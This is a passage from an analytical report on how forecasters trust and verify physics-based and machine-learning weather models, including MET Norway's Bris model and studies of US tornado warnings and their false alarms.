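Concern that forecasters rely too heavily on computers long predates machine learning. In 1977 Leonard Snellman, a senior NWS scientist, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* of a "meteorological cancer", the growing tendency of forecasters to pass on computer output instead of practising meteorology. He was worried about guidance from physics-based models and statistical corrections.

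Forecasters in the AI2ES interviews raised the same concern. One who favoured physics-based models for extremes feared that people would come to trust a learned tool and then use it outside the conditions it was trained for. This happened to a small extent in the 2022 trial, where the developers trained the guidance for lead times of up to two and a half hours but ran it out to four, although participants did not rely heavily on the later hours.

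Explanations can make people over-rely on a model even more. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

An invented example shows how an experiment could miss this. A forecaster makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with guidance that is right 80 times:

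| | Accepts right guidance (of 80) | Rejects wrong guidance (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| With explanations | 72 | 6 | 78 |

With the explanations, the forecaster makes two more correct decisions overall, so the explanations would look helpful in a trial that counted only correct decisions. But the forecaster also follows wrong guidance 14 times instead of 8. If the guidance tends to be wrong on the most dangerous days, the explanations do more harm than good.

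The storm studies did not measure whether explanations help forecasters catch faulty guidance. The AI2ES interviews recorded what forecasters said about trust, and in the 2022 trial everyone who had the machine-learning guidance also had the explanations. Flora and colleagues say participants may have trusted the guidance too much, and cite research in which novices were more prone to this than experts. Their own results are mildly reassuring, because on days when NWS forecasters with the guidance did badly, those without it did badly too. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in the guidance for past storms and counting how many of them forecasters catch with and without explanations.

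Loss of skill is harder to detect because it could take years. In the 2022 trial, researchers and other participants from outside the NWS used the learned guidance, and their combined forecast was about as good as or better than those of individual NWS forecasters without it. Averaging several people's maps gave the outsiders an advantage, and the NWS forecasters had little practice with the underlying ensemble. Still, the result suggests that good guidance can make up for a lot of missing expertise on ordinary days. This helps a small weather service, but it also gives forecasters less reason to practise the skills they will need when the guidance fails.

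A weather service could monitor this by asking forecasters, on some days, to draw one map before they open the machine-learning guidance and a second map afterwards. Scoring both maps would show whether the guidance improved the forecast and, over several years, whether unaided forecasts were getting worse. In the 2022 trial, participants who described their routine mostly used the guidance at the start of their work and again at the end, which leaves no unaided forecast to score.

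## Norwegian duty forecasters examine their own models

Duty forecasters at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) have firm opinions about the physics-based models they have long used. In *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026) collected those opinions and asked what would make the forecasters trust machine-learning models too.

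The institute already verifies its models regularly, but mainly to monitor them, which does little to help forecasters decide which model to trust during a shift. The workshops were meant to help them make that decision. Fifty forecasters attended, in Tromsø in April 2024, Bergen in December 2024 and Oslo in June 2025. Their duties included warnings, aviation, offshore energy and television.

Each workshop lasted about three hours and began with a talk on verification and the latest seasonal scores for the region. The forecasters then wrote types of weather on sticky notes and placed them on a board. One axis showed how well they thought the models forecast each type, and the other showed how sure they were.

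They had three main physics-based models to comment on:

- The IFS is ECMWF's global model, with a grid of about 9 km.
- MEPS is a 30-member regional ensemble with a 2.5 km grid, which Norway runs with Sweden, Finland and Estonia.
- AROME-Arctic is a closely related 2.5 km model for the Barents Sea, Svalbard and northern Norway.

Only 44% of the notes named a model. Of these, 58% were about MEPS, 31% about the IFS and 7% about AROME-Arctic. Remes and colleagues sort the opinions by type of weather, not by model, so the study can't show which model the forecasters preferred. Forecasters discussed learned models only in Bergen and Oslo, where they talked about trust in general and named no particular model.

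### Impressions beside statistics

About 60% of the notes were negative. Forecasters were highly confident in most of these and generally less confident in the positive ones. This may be because a missed snowfall brings complaints and a correct forecast brings none. The 60% is a share of notes, so it doesn't measure how often the models fail.

The institute's later verification reports provide a check on these opinions. MET Norway (2026) covers the winter of 2025–26, and *Verification of Operational Weather Prediction Models* (Lillegraven, Noer and Østvand, 2026) covers the following spring. Both combine seasonal scores with cases that forecasters wrote up.

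| Weather | Forecasters' opinion | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Air pressure | Good | Small errors |
| Wind | Good at moderate speeds and over the sea; worse in strong winds and rough terrain | All models better at low speeds than high; IFS much too weak in the mountains |
| Temperature | Mostly good, but too warm on the coldest winter nights | Both regional models too warm in a January cold spell in the north |
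| Rain and snow | Good for widespread rain; worse for showers and heavy rain | Larger errors for very small and very large amounts; no separate score for showers |
| Fog and cloud | Poor | No seasonal score; several cases of missed low cloud |

The reports support most of these opinions and don't clearly contradict any. However, the forecasters had seen the latest scores just before they wrote their notes, and model developers and verification scientists led the discussion. The three people who wrote the spring report also worked on the workshop study. Collecting the notes before showing the scores would have made the agreement much better evidence that experience alone leads forecasters to the right conclusions.

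A forecaster's impression can also be more accurate than the statistics, because wind blows snow past a gauge and the gauge records less than fell. If a model predicts 14 mm of precipitation and snow equivalent to 20 mm of water falls, but the gauge catches only 14 mm, the forecast gets a perfect score even though a forecaster who complains that the model is too dry is correct. MET Norway's staff suspect that this happens along the coast and in the fjords.

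Averages can also hide faults. MEPS was too warm on cold January nights at some northern stations but too cold on snow-covered mountain tops in spring. At Sjufjellet, on 14 May 2026, it forecast −5.4 °C when the temperature was −1.3 °C. An average over both kinds of place and season would partly cancel these errors, but a forecaster who works on avalanche warnings would remember the ones on mountain tops.

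### One snowfall against a whole winter

On 7 January 2026, MEPS forecast 40 cm of snow in Agder, in southern Norway, which would have justified an orange warning. The IFS forecast almost none. According to MET Norway, the forecaster trusted the IFS more, and it turned out to be right. The forecaster could not have chosen between the two models from their scores that winter, because they scored very similarly for precipitation.

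That success should change the forecaster's trust only slightly. Suppose the forecaster thinks the IFS wins either 60% or 40% of such disagreements and considers the two rates equally likely. After one win, the odds in favour of the higher rate are 60 to 40, and the chance that the IFS will be right next time rises from 50% to

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

A forecaster who has just avoided a needless orange warning will probably feel much surer of the IFS than that.

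On 6 March 2026, a yellow warning for gusts above 35 m/s was in force for the most populated area of Svalbard, based mainly on AROME-Arctic. AROME-Arctic had forecast a maximum wind of 55 knots at Longyearbyen airport that day and the IFS had forecast 20 knots, while the airport recorded 30 knots. One mountain station recorded a gust just above the warning threshold, but gusts in the town stayed well below it. Lillegraven and colleagues conclude that the resulting flight cancellations appear unnecessary in hindsight.

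Over the season, the two models scored about equally well on Svalbard, so that day alone is weak evidence for favouring the IFS there. AROME-Arctic tended to forecast winds that were too strong and the IFS winds that were too weak, so switching to the IFS would reduce false alarms but increase misses. On that day, the midpoint of the two forecasts, 37.5 knots, would have been closer to the observed wind than either forecast.

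The individual cases of missed low cloud are much better evidence than one surprising snowfall, because the error recurred and had a visible physical cause. The regional models failed to form cloud in a shallow moist layer that the IFS represented better, and vertical profiles of the atmosphere showed that they were too dry in that layer. This happened in January and February, and again on 17 May, Norway's national day, when the public forecast was for a sunny morning in Tromsø and the sky was grey. However, complaints from the public probably bring missed snow and cloud to light more often than unexpected sunshine.

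At the workshops, forecasters asked for a tool to look up how models had performed in similar weather. For the Agder snowfall, it could find every past day when one model forecast heavy snow and the other almost none. Choosing days by forecast rather than outcome would include the false alarms. But such disagreements may be rare, and ten would be too few to establish which model is better.

### Bris and strong winds

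The forecasters in Bergen and Oslo said they would trust learned models if they performed at least as well as physics-based ones, especially on the weather that matters most for decisions. They wanted case studies of extremes, information about the training data, and forecasts that made physical sense. They also wanted both kinds of model to run side by side in their usual tools for 6 to 12 months.

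These conditions can apply to the institute's own learned model, Bris. According to Kristiansen (2025), the institute began using Bris pre-operationally in November 2024, a month before the Bergen workshop. Bris extends the design of ECMWF's AIFS with a grid spaced at 31 km over most of the world and 2.5 km over the Nordic countries. Its developers trained the first version on 43 years of ERA5, then on 3.3 years of analyses that included fine detail from MEPS.

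In *Regional data-driven weather modeling with a global stretched-grid*, Nipen, Haugen and colleagues (2024) tested that version against Norwegian weather stations from June 2023 to May 2024. They scored strong-wind forecasts with the chance-corrected measure that Gilbert had proposed for tornado forecasts. At a lead time of 60 hours, Bris beat the IFS at most wind speeds, largely because the IFS represents mountain winds poorly. Bris scored close to MEPS for winds up to about 15 m/s but worse above that.

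For the strongest wind in each 24-hour period, Bris did worse than MEPS over a wider range of speeds. This result matters more for warnings, which often depend more on how strong the wind will get than on the exact hour. Bris forecast too few strong winds because it was trained to minimise squared error, which penalises a misplaced storm twice and so favours smooth forecasts.

Bris did much better on temperature, with errors about as small as those of MEPS forecasts started 24 hours later. But its daily minimum temperatures were too warm, which forecasters also complained about on cold winter nights. A forecaster who judged Bris by those nights might miss a large improvement in ordinary temperature forecasts.

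### Windstorm Poly and the missing balance

Windstorm Poly struck the Netherlands on 5 July 2023, after the period covered by Bris's training data. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of the storm from Bris and the main MEPS run. Six hours ahead, Bris placed the storm's centre within about 17 km of its position in the analysis, and MEPS within 14 km. The strongest surface wind was 23.5 m/s in Bris, 26.1 m/s in MEPS and 26.4 m/s in the analysis.

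Averaged over the area, however, Bris had the smaller wind error, even though the other model forecast the storm's peak wind better. The difference was more serious thirty hours ahead, when Bris underestimated the strong winds above the surface on the storm's southern side by at least 10 m/s.

Bris also violated a basic balance of forces. Air starts to move from high pressure towards low pressure, but the Earth's rotation turns it aside. High above the ground, and away from the centre of a storm, the two effects nearly cancel, so the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. On a surface of constant pressure, it means that

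wind speed = (g / f) × slope of the surface,

where g and f are, as before, gravity and the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. At 55° north, a wind of 20 m/s requires a slope of about 24 m per 100 km, or 0.6 m between neighbouring Bris grid points. An error of only half a metre between two neighbours would change the wind implied by the slope by about 16 m/s.

Pasquini and colleagues found fine-scale noise in all of Bris's output, and this noise produced false slopes of this kind. Bris's departures from balance were much larger than those in MEPS or the analysis, and they grew with lead time.

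Forecasters would notice this because they read wind from pressure charts. Closely spaced pressure lines mean strong wind, and the wind arrows should run roughly along them. In Bris, the lines were jagged and the wind often didn't match the local pressure gradient. Forecasters also look for places where air flows together, because that air must rise or sink, and rising air produces cloud and rain. The patterns of converging air and vertical motion matched in MEPS, but noise disrupted the match at small scales in Bris. The problem could easily go undetected in scores based on weather station data, because the noise was weakest near the ground.

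Averaging Bris's output over squares of 13 by 13 grid points, about 32 km across, removed most of the noise and brought the winds much closer to balance. It could not restore the missing peak winds, because training had smoothed them out. Once the researchers had fitted a smooth curve to the pressure field, Bris's winds largely satisfied the balance for curved winds around a storm's centre, which FourCastNet's did not. Bris stayed closer to this balance than the analysis did. Real storms depart from it where they change quickly, and Bris reproduced too little of that departure.

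This was one storm, with data only every six hours, so it is weak evidence of how often Bris misses peak winds. The noise is better established, because it appeared at every time the researchers examined and did not seem to depend on the storm. Messori and colleagues cite another study's warning that individual cases can easily lead to different conclusions than a larger sample would.

### A newer Bris

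Norwegian developers have since built an ensemble version, described in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid* (Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues, 2025). They trained it on a form of CRPS with an added term that compares the forecast with the analysis at each length scale. This term makes the maps more coherent, although some noise remains.

From April 2025 to March 2026, Bris's CRPS at 254 Norwegian stations was on average 13% lower than that of MEPS for temperature and 10% lower for pressure, but less than 1% lower for wind. Its forecasts of the probability that wind would exceed a given speed were about as good as those of MEPS or slightly worse at every threshold. Nordhagen and colleagues say weak winds probably dominate the overall score. The small gain in average wind score is therefore a weak reason to choose Bris for gale warnings.

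Their later results cover Storm Dave, which brought red warnings to parts of the Norwegian coast on 5 April 2026. Two days ahead, both Bris and MEPS gave high probabilities of strong-gale winds along the exposed southern coast, but low probabilities at some stations where such winds occurred. Bris underestimated the peak, partly because its forecasts were six hours apart and the strongest winds came in between. It also gave high probabilities over a broader area than MEPS did, which may be a sign of overconfidence, since the Bris ensemble generally had too little spread.

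The ensemble version has run internally four times a day since October 2025. This can count as the trial period the forecasters wanted only if they have been comparing it with MEPS during their shifts. Experience with the older, smoother version is a poor guide to this one.

### After the workshops

Remes and colleagues report plans to verify more of the variables that forecasters asked for and to calculate scores for particular weather situations. They did not measure whether the workshops changed how anyone used a model. The spring 2026 verification report, published about a year after the Oslo workshop, still covers only the three physics-based models. The developers compare Bris with MEPS separately, in real time, as Ingstad, Haugen and colleagues describe in *Bris*.

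The study also doesn't compare warnings from before and after the workshops, so it can't show whether the workshops improved them. Tromsø held its workshop 14 months before Oslo, so researchers could have tested this by comparing how the two offices' warnings changed during that period and recording which model the forecaster relied on each time.

Such a test would need scores for yellow warnings as well as orange and red ones, because there are too few severe events to test on alone. At the workshops, forecasters pointed out that the institute mostly verifies orange and red warnings, and asked it to evaluate yellow ones systematically too.

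## US tornado warnings: false alarms, misses and public trust

Forecasters can look up how a model has scored, but most people judge a warning service by the warnings they receive. The best-studied case is the US tornado warning. A local National Weather Service office issues one when someone sights a tornado or radar indicates one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025). Studies of how the public responds to these warnings therefore concern decisions that forecasters made mostly from observations, and applying the findings to machine-learning models is an extrapolation.

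### The national record

Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) assessed the warnings for a government inspector general in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, using data up to fiscal year 2022. The table gives the current goals; some earlier years had slightly different ones.

| Measure | Goal | Record since fiscal year 2011 |
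|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | At least 72% | Consistently missed |
| Average lead time | At least 13 minutes | Consistently missed |
| False alarm ratio | At most 71% | Met in 9 of 12 years |

NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* reports yearly detection rates that include 57%, 58% and 61%, and its figures imply an average lead time of about eight minutes since 2017. Graham (2026) counts 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025. If 71% were false alarms, about 2,100 were not followed by a tornado.

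Warning results are better than average for the most dangerous tornadoes. Those in the top three of the six strength classes make up only 3% of the total, and the NWS has met its lead-time goal for them since 2008.

The official lead time is also longer than many people would expect. In December 2022, a tornado near Dallas stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after it touched down. Public documents define lead time as the interval between the warning and the tornado, which here would be zero. The NWS instead averages over every minute the tornado was on the ground, counting zero for the minutes before the warning and up to nine minutes for the end of the track, which gives 2.65 minutes. That is a fair average for the whole path, but the people where the tornado touched down had no warning.

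### Lowering the threshold

A service can detect more tornadoes without forecasting any better, simply by warning on weaker evidence. Suppose forecasters can sort a season's storms into four groups with calibrated probabilities:

| Chance of a tornado | Storms | Tornadoes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

The results then depend on where they set the threshold for a warning:

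| Warn at | Warnings | Hits | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 50 | 30 | 30% | 40% |
| 30% or more | 150 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| 10% or more | 450 | 90 | 90% | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 30% to 10% catches 30 more tornadoes but adds 270 false alarms, nine for each extra tornado caught. Only a better forecast could both catch more tornadoes and lower the false alarm ratio. If forecasters could rule out half of the storms in the second group and so raise its 30 tornadoes to a 60% chance, they would detect 60% of tornadoes with a false alarm ratio of 40%.

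The NWS seems instead to have raised its threshold for issuing warnings. Detection and lead time declined after 2011, while the false alarm ratio improved slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite the explanation in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) that forecasters began to require stronger evidence in order to reduce false alarms. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much false alarms discourage people from sheltering.

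### Do false alarms stop people sheltering?

Some of the evidence for a "cry wolf" effect comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas of the United States with different false alarm ratios. They estimated that deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. But casualty records do not show who sheltered, and areas with many false alarms may have other disadvantages that the statistical model did not fully account for.

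For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) used 804 phone interviews with households, held soon after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. They compared what people said they had done with their county's false alarm ratio over three years. Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that people sheltered rather than did nothing were about 39% lower. If 80 people sheltered for every 20 who did nothing in one county, about 71 would shelter for every 29 who did nothing in a county with a ratio ten points higher.

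That result is weaker than one would expect from 804 interviews. The study sampled one county per event, so it compares at most 17 different false alarm ratios. The events also ranged from warnings with no tornado to tornadoes in the second-highest strength class, and people facing a violent tornado have more reason to shelter, whatever their county's false alarm ratio. In addition, 11% of the sampled households took part, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of residents. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution in interpreting the result.

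A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the effect in four surveys with 4,162 participants in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Participants who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves. False alarms are unlikely to have made them more careful. People who follow the weather closely may notice more false alarms and also respond to more warnings.

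### Why the results differ

The studies take false alarm ratios from either official records or residents' impressions, and the two barely agree. In the phone interviews, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although most of the areas had a ratio above 50%. Lim and colleagues also found no correlation between the perceived and actual ratios.

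This gap is the main problem with the simple "cry wolf" account, because false alarms seem unlikely to discourage residents from sheltering if they don't know their county has many of them. Residents might get into the habit of ignoring sirens without keeping count, or the counties might differ in some other way that affects sheltering. The interviews cannot show which explanation is correct.

The NWS does not announce when a warning was a false alarm, so residents get little help in keeping count of them. Residents also disagree about what "false alarm" means. Of those interviewed, about 41% described a reasonable warning for something that did not happen, 35% described a warning without good cause, and 7% thought of siren tests and malfunctions.

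The official categories also don't match what a resident experiences. Suppose a warning covers 1,000 km² and a tornado damages a strip 10 km long and 100 m wide. The NWS records a hit, but the strip covers only 1 km², so 99.9% of the warned area escapes damage. A resident on the far side may see only rain. Reducing the official false alarm ratio from 75% to 70% would hardly change that person's experience, but drawing smaller warning areas would. The NWS did this in 2007, when it stopped warning whole counties. Claims Journal (2017) reports that the national false alarm ratio averaged about 76% in the decade before the 2007 tornado in Greensburg, Kansas, and about 73% in the decade after. Those figures don't count the people in safe parts of a county who no longer received a warning.

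The outcomes studied also differ. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the NWS, and lower trust to a weaker response to future warnings. Trainor and colleagues point out that this response was hypothetical. People who say in a survey that they would ignore the next warning may still take shelter when it comes.

### The cost of misses

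If missed tornadoes also reduce trust, a service cannot protect its reputation just by warning less often. After a weak tornado hit a neighbourhood in Port St. Lucie, Florida, in August 2026, some residents said that alerts had come too late or not at all (Solache, 2026, *Port St. Lucie residents say tornado alerts came too late*). In October, meteorologists and weather enthusiasts criticised the NWS after radar showed what looked like tornado debris near San Mateo, New Mexico, with no warning in force. Gerard (2026), in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, argues that such problems are not specifically due to the budget and staffing cuts of the previous two years. Neither article measures whether people trusted the next warning less.

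For the invented storms above, the choice of threshold depends heavily on the disputed effect of false alarms on people's response to warnings. Suppose that 75% of people shelter when warned if the false alarm ratio is 60%, that nobody shelters without a warning, and that every tornado threatens the same number of people. With a threshold of 30%, 60% of tornadoes are warned of, so 60% × 75%, or 45%, of threatened people shelter. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the share of tornadoes warned of to 90%, but it also triples the number of warnings and raises the false alarm ratio to 80%. By Trainor and colleagues' estimate, and leaving aside people who only look for more information, the share who respond to a warning would fall to about 53%. Then 90% × 53%, or 48%, of threatened people would shelter, only 3 points more than with the higher threshold. If Lim and colleagues are right that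 the ratio makes no difference, the figure would be 90% × 75%, or 68%.

So the same change could be nearly useless or save many lives. Bewley and colleagues found that the NWS does not measure the public's response, so it lacks the data to find out which. It had planned to survey partners such as emergency managers, but the questions would not provide the missing data. NOAA has agreed to assess how its communication about tornadoes affects what people do.

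### Stating the probability

Unlike surveys, laboratory experiments can control the number of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads after seeing a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid. The researchers varied how often that advice was a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that there were 354 participants and that the "cry wolf" effect was significant but moderate. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance, but adding the probability of freezing did.

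The effect may be clearer in this experiment because participants made many decisions in quick succession and learned the result each time. A household may receive only a few tornado warnings a year and never hear how they turned out. Deciding whether to salt a road is also a poor proxy for deciding whether to take children to a shelter at night. The experiment shows that false alarms can reduce compliance, but it doesn't measure the size of that effect in Oklahoma.

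A second experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested the wording of warnings in a game based on the cost–loss rule. It reports that more people took the protective action when given probabilities than when given flat recommendations, because a recommendation that sounds certain loses more credibility when nothing happens. Combining a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the risk had led to the recommendation was not an adequate substitute for giving the probability.

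Forecasters need to word tornado probabilities carefully. The chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area, say 30%, is much higher than the chance that one will hit a particular house. A resident who confuses the two will think the forecasts were badly wrong after a few warnings in which the house isn't hit. A resident who is told only the chance for the house, which might be well below 1%, may not shelter at all. Forecasters therefore have to advise residents that a few minutes in a basement are worth it even at such low odds.

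### Model errors and message errors

From a resident's point of view, a tornado without an alert is a failure of the warning, whatever its cause. The remedy depends on where the failure occurred:

| Step | Possible error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast model | It gives a dangerous storm a 5% chance | Improve or recalibrate the model |
| Decision to warn | It gives 25%, but the office warns only at 30% | Reconsider the threshold |
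| Message | The warning names the wrong town or time | Check the text before release |
| Delivery | The alert reaches phones ten minutes late | Repair the alert system |

The complaints from Port St. Lucie fit more than one of these rows. To tell which rows apply, a service needs to record the model's output, the time of the decision, the text it sent and when phones received it. Without that record, the service might retrain a good model when the fault was in the alert system.

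Language models can also introduce errors when they reword a correct forecast. Tupper proposes using AI to translate urgent cyclone warnings, which could help people who would otherwise not understand them. But if a translation changes "before 6:40" to "before 7:40", readers could act an hour too late, and the forecast's accuracy score would not reflect the error. A program can check every time, number and place name against the original before the warning is released. It is less likely to detect that "stay indoors" has become "leave your home", so someone fluent in the language should check translations of the standard instructions in advance.

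### From forecasters' warnings to learned models

Researchers have measured how often learned models detect dangerous weather and raise false alarms, for example in tests on local storms and flash floods. The tornado studies measure how people respond to warnings from human forecasters. Applying their findings to learned models assumes that people react to errors in the same way whatever produced the forecast. Olivetti and colleagues had to make a similar assumption when they penalised weather models for the loss of trust that false alarms would cause. Because Trainor and Lim disagree, it is worth treating that penalty as a scenario and testing a range of values, including zero.

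The source of a forecast could matter because people distinguish reasonable mistakes from unjustified warnings. They might excuse a forecaster who saw rotation on radar but not a program that nobody can question. Or they might assume that a computer is more objective. Researchers could test this by repeating the road-salting experiment with identical advice, attributed at random to a forecaster, a machine-learning model or a forecaster using one. Since every group would see the same false alarms, differences in how quickly compliance fell would show the effect of the attributed source.

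The threshold example applies to learned models without assuming anything about psychology. Suppose an upgrade makes a model's probabilities a third too low, and the office still issues warnings at 30% or higher. Storms previously rated at 60% now get 40% and still trigger a warning, but those previously rated at 30% get 20% and don't. Detection falls from 60% to 30%, while the false alarm ratio improves from 60% to 40%. An office that tracked only false alarms would think the upgrade had helped until it received complaints about missed tornadoes.
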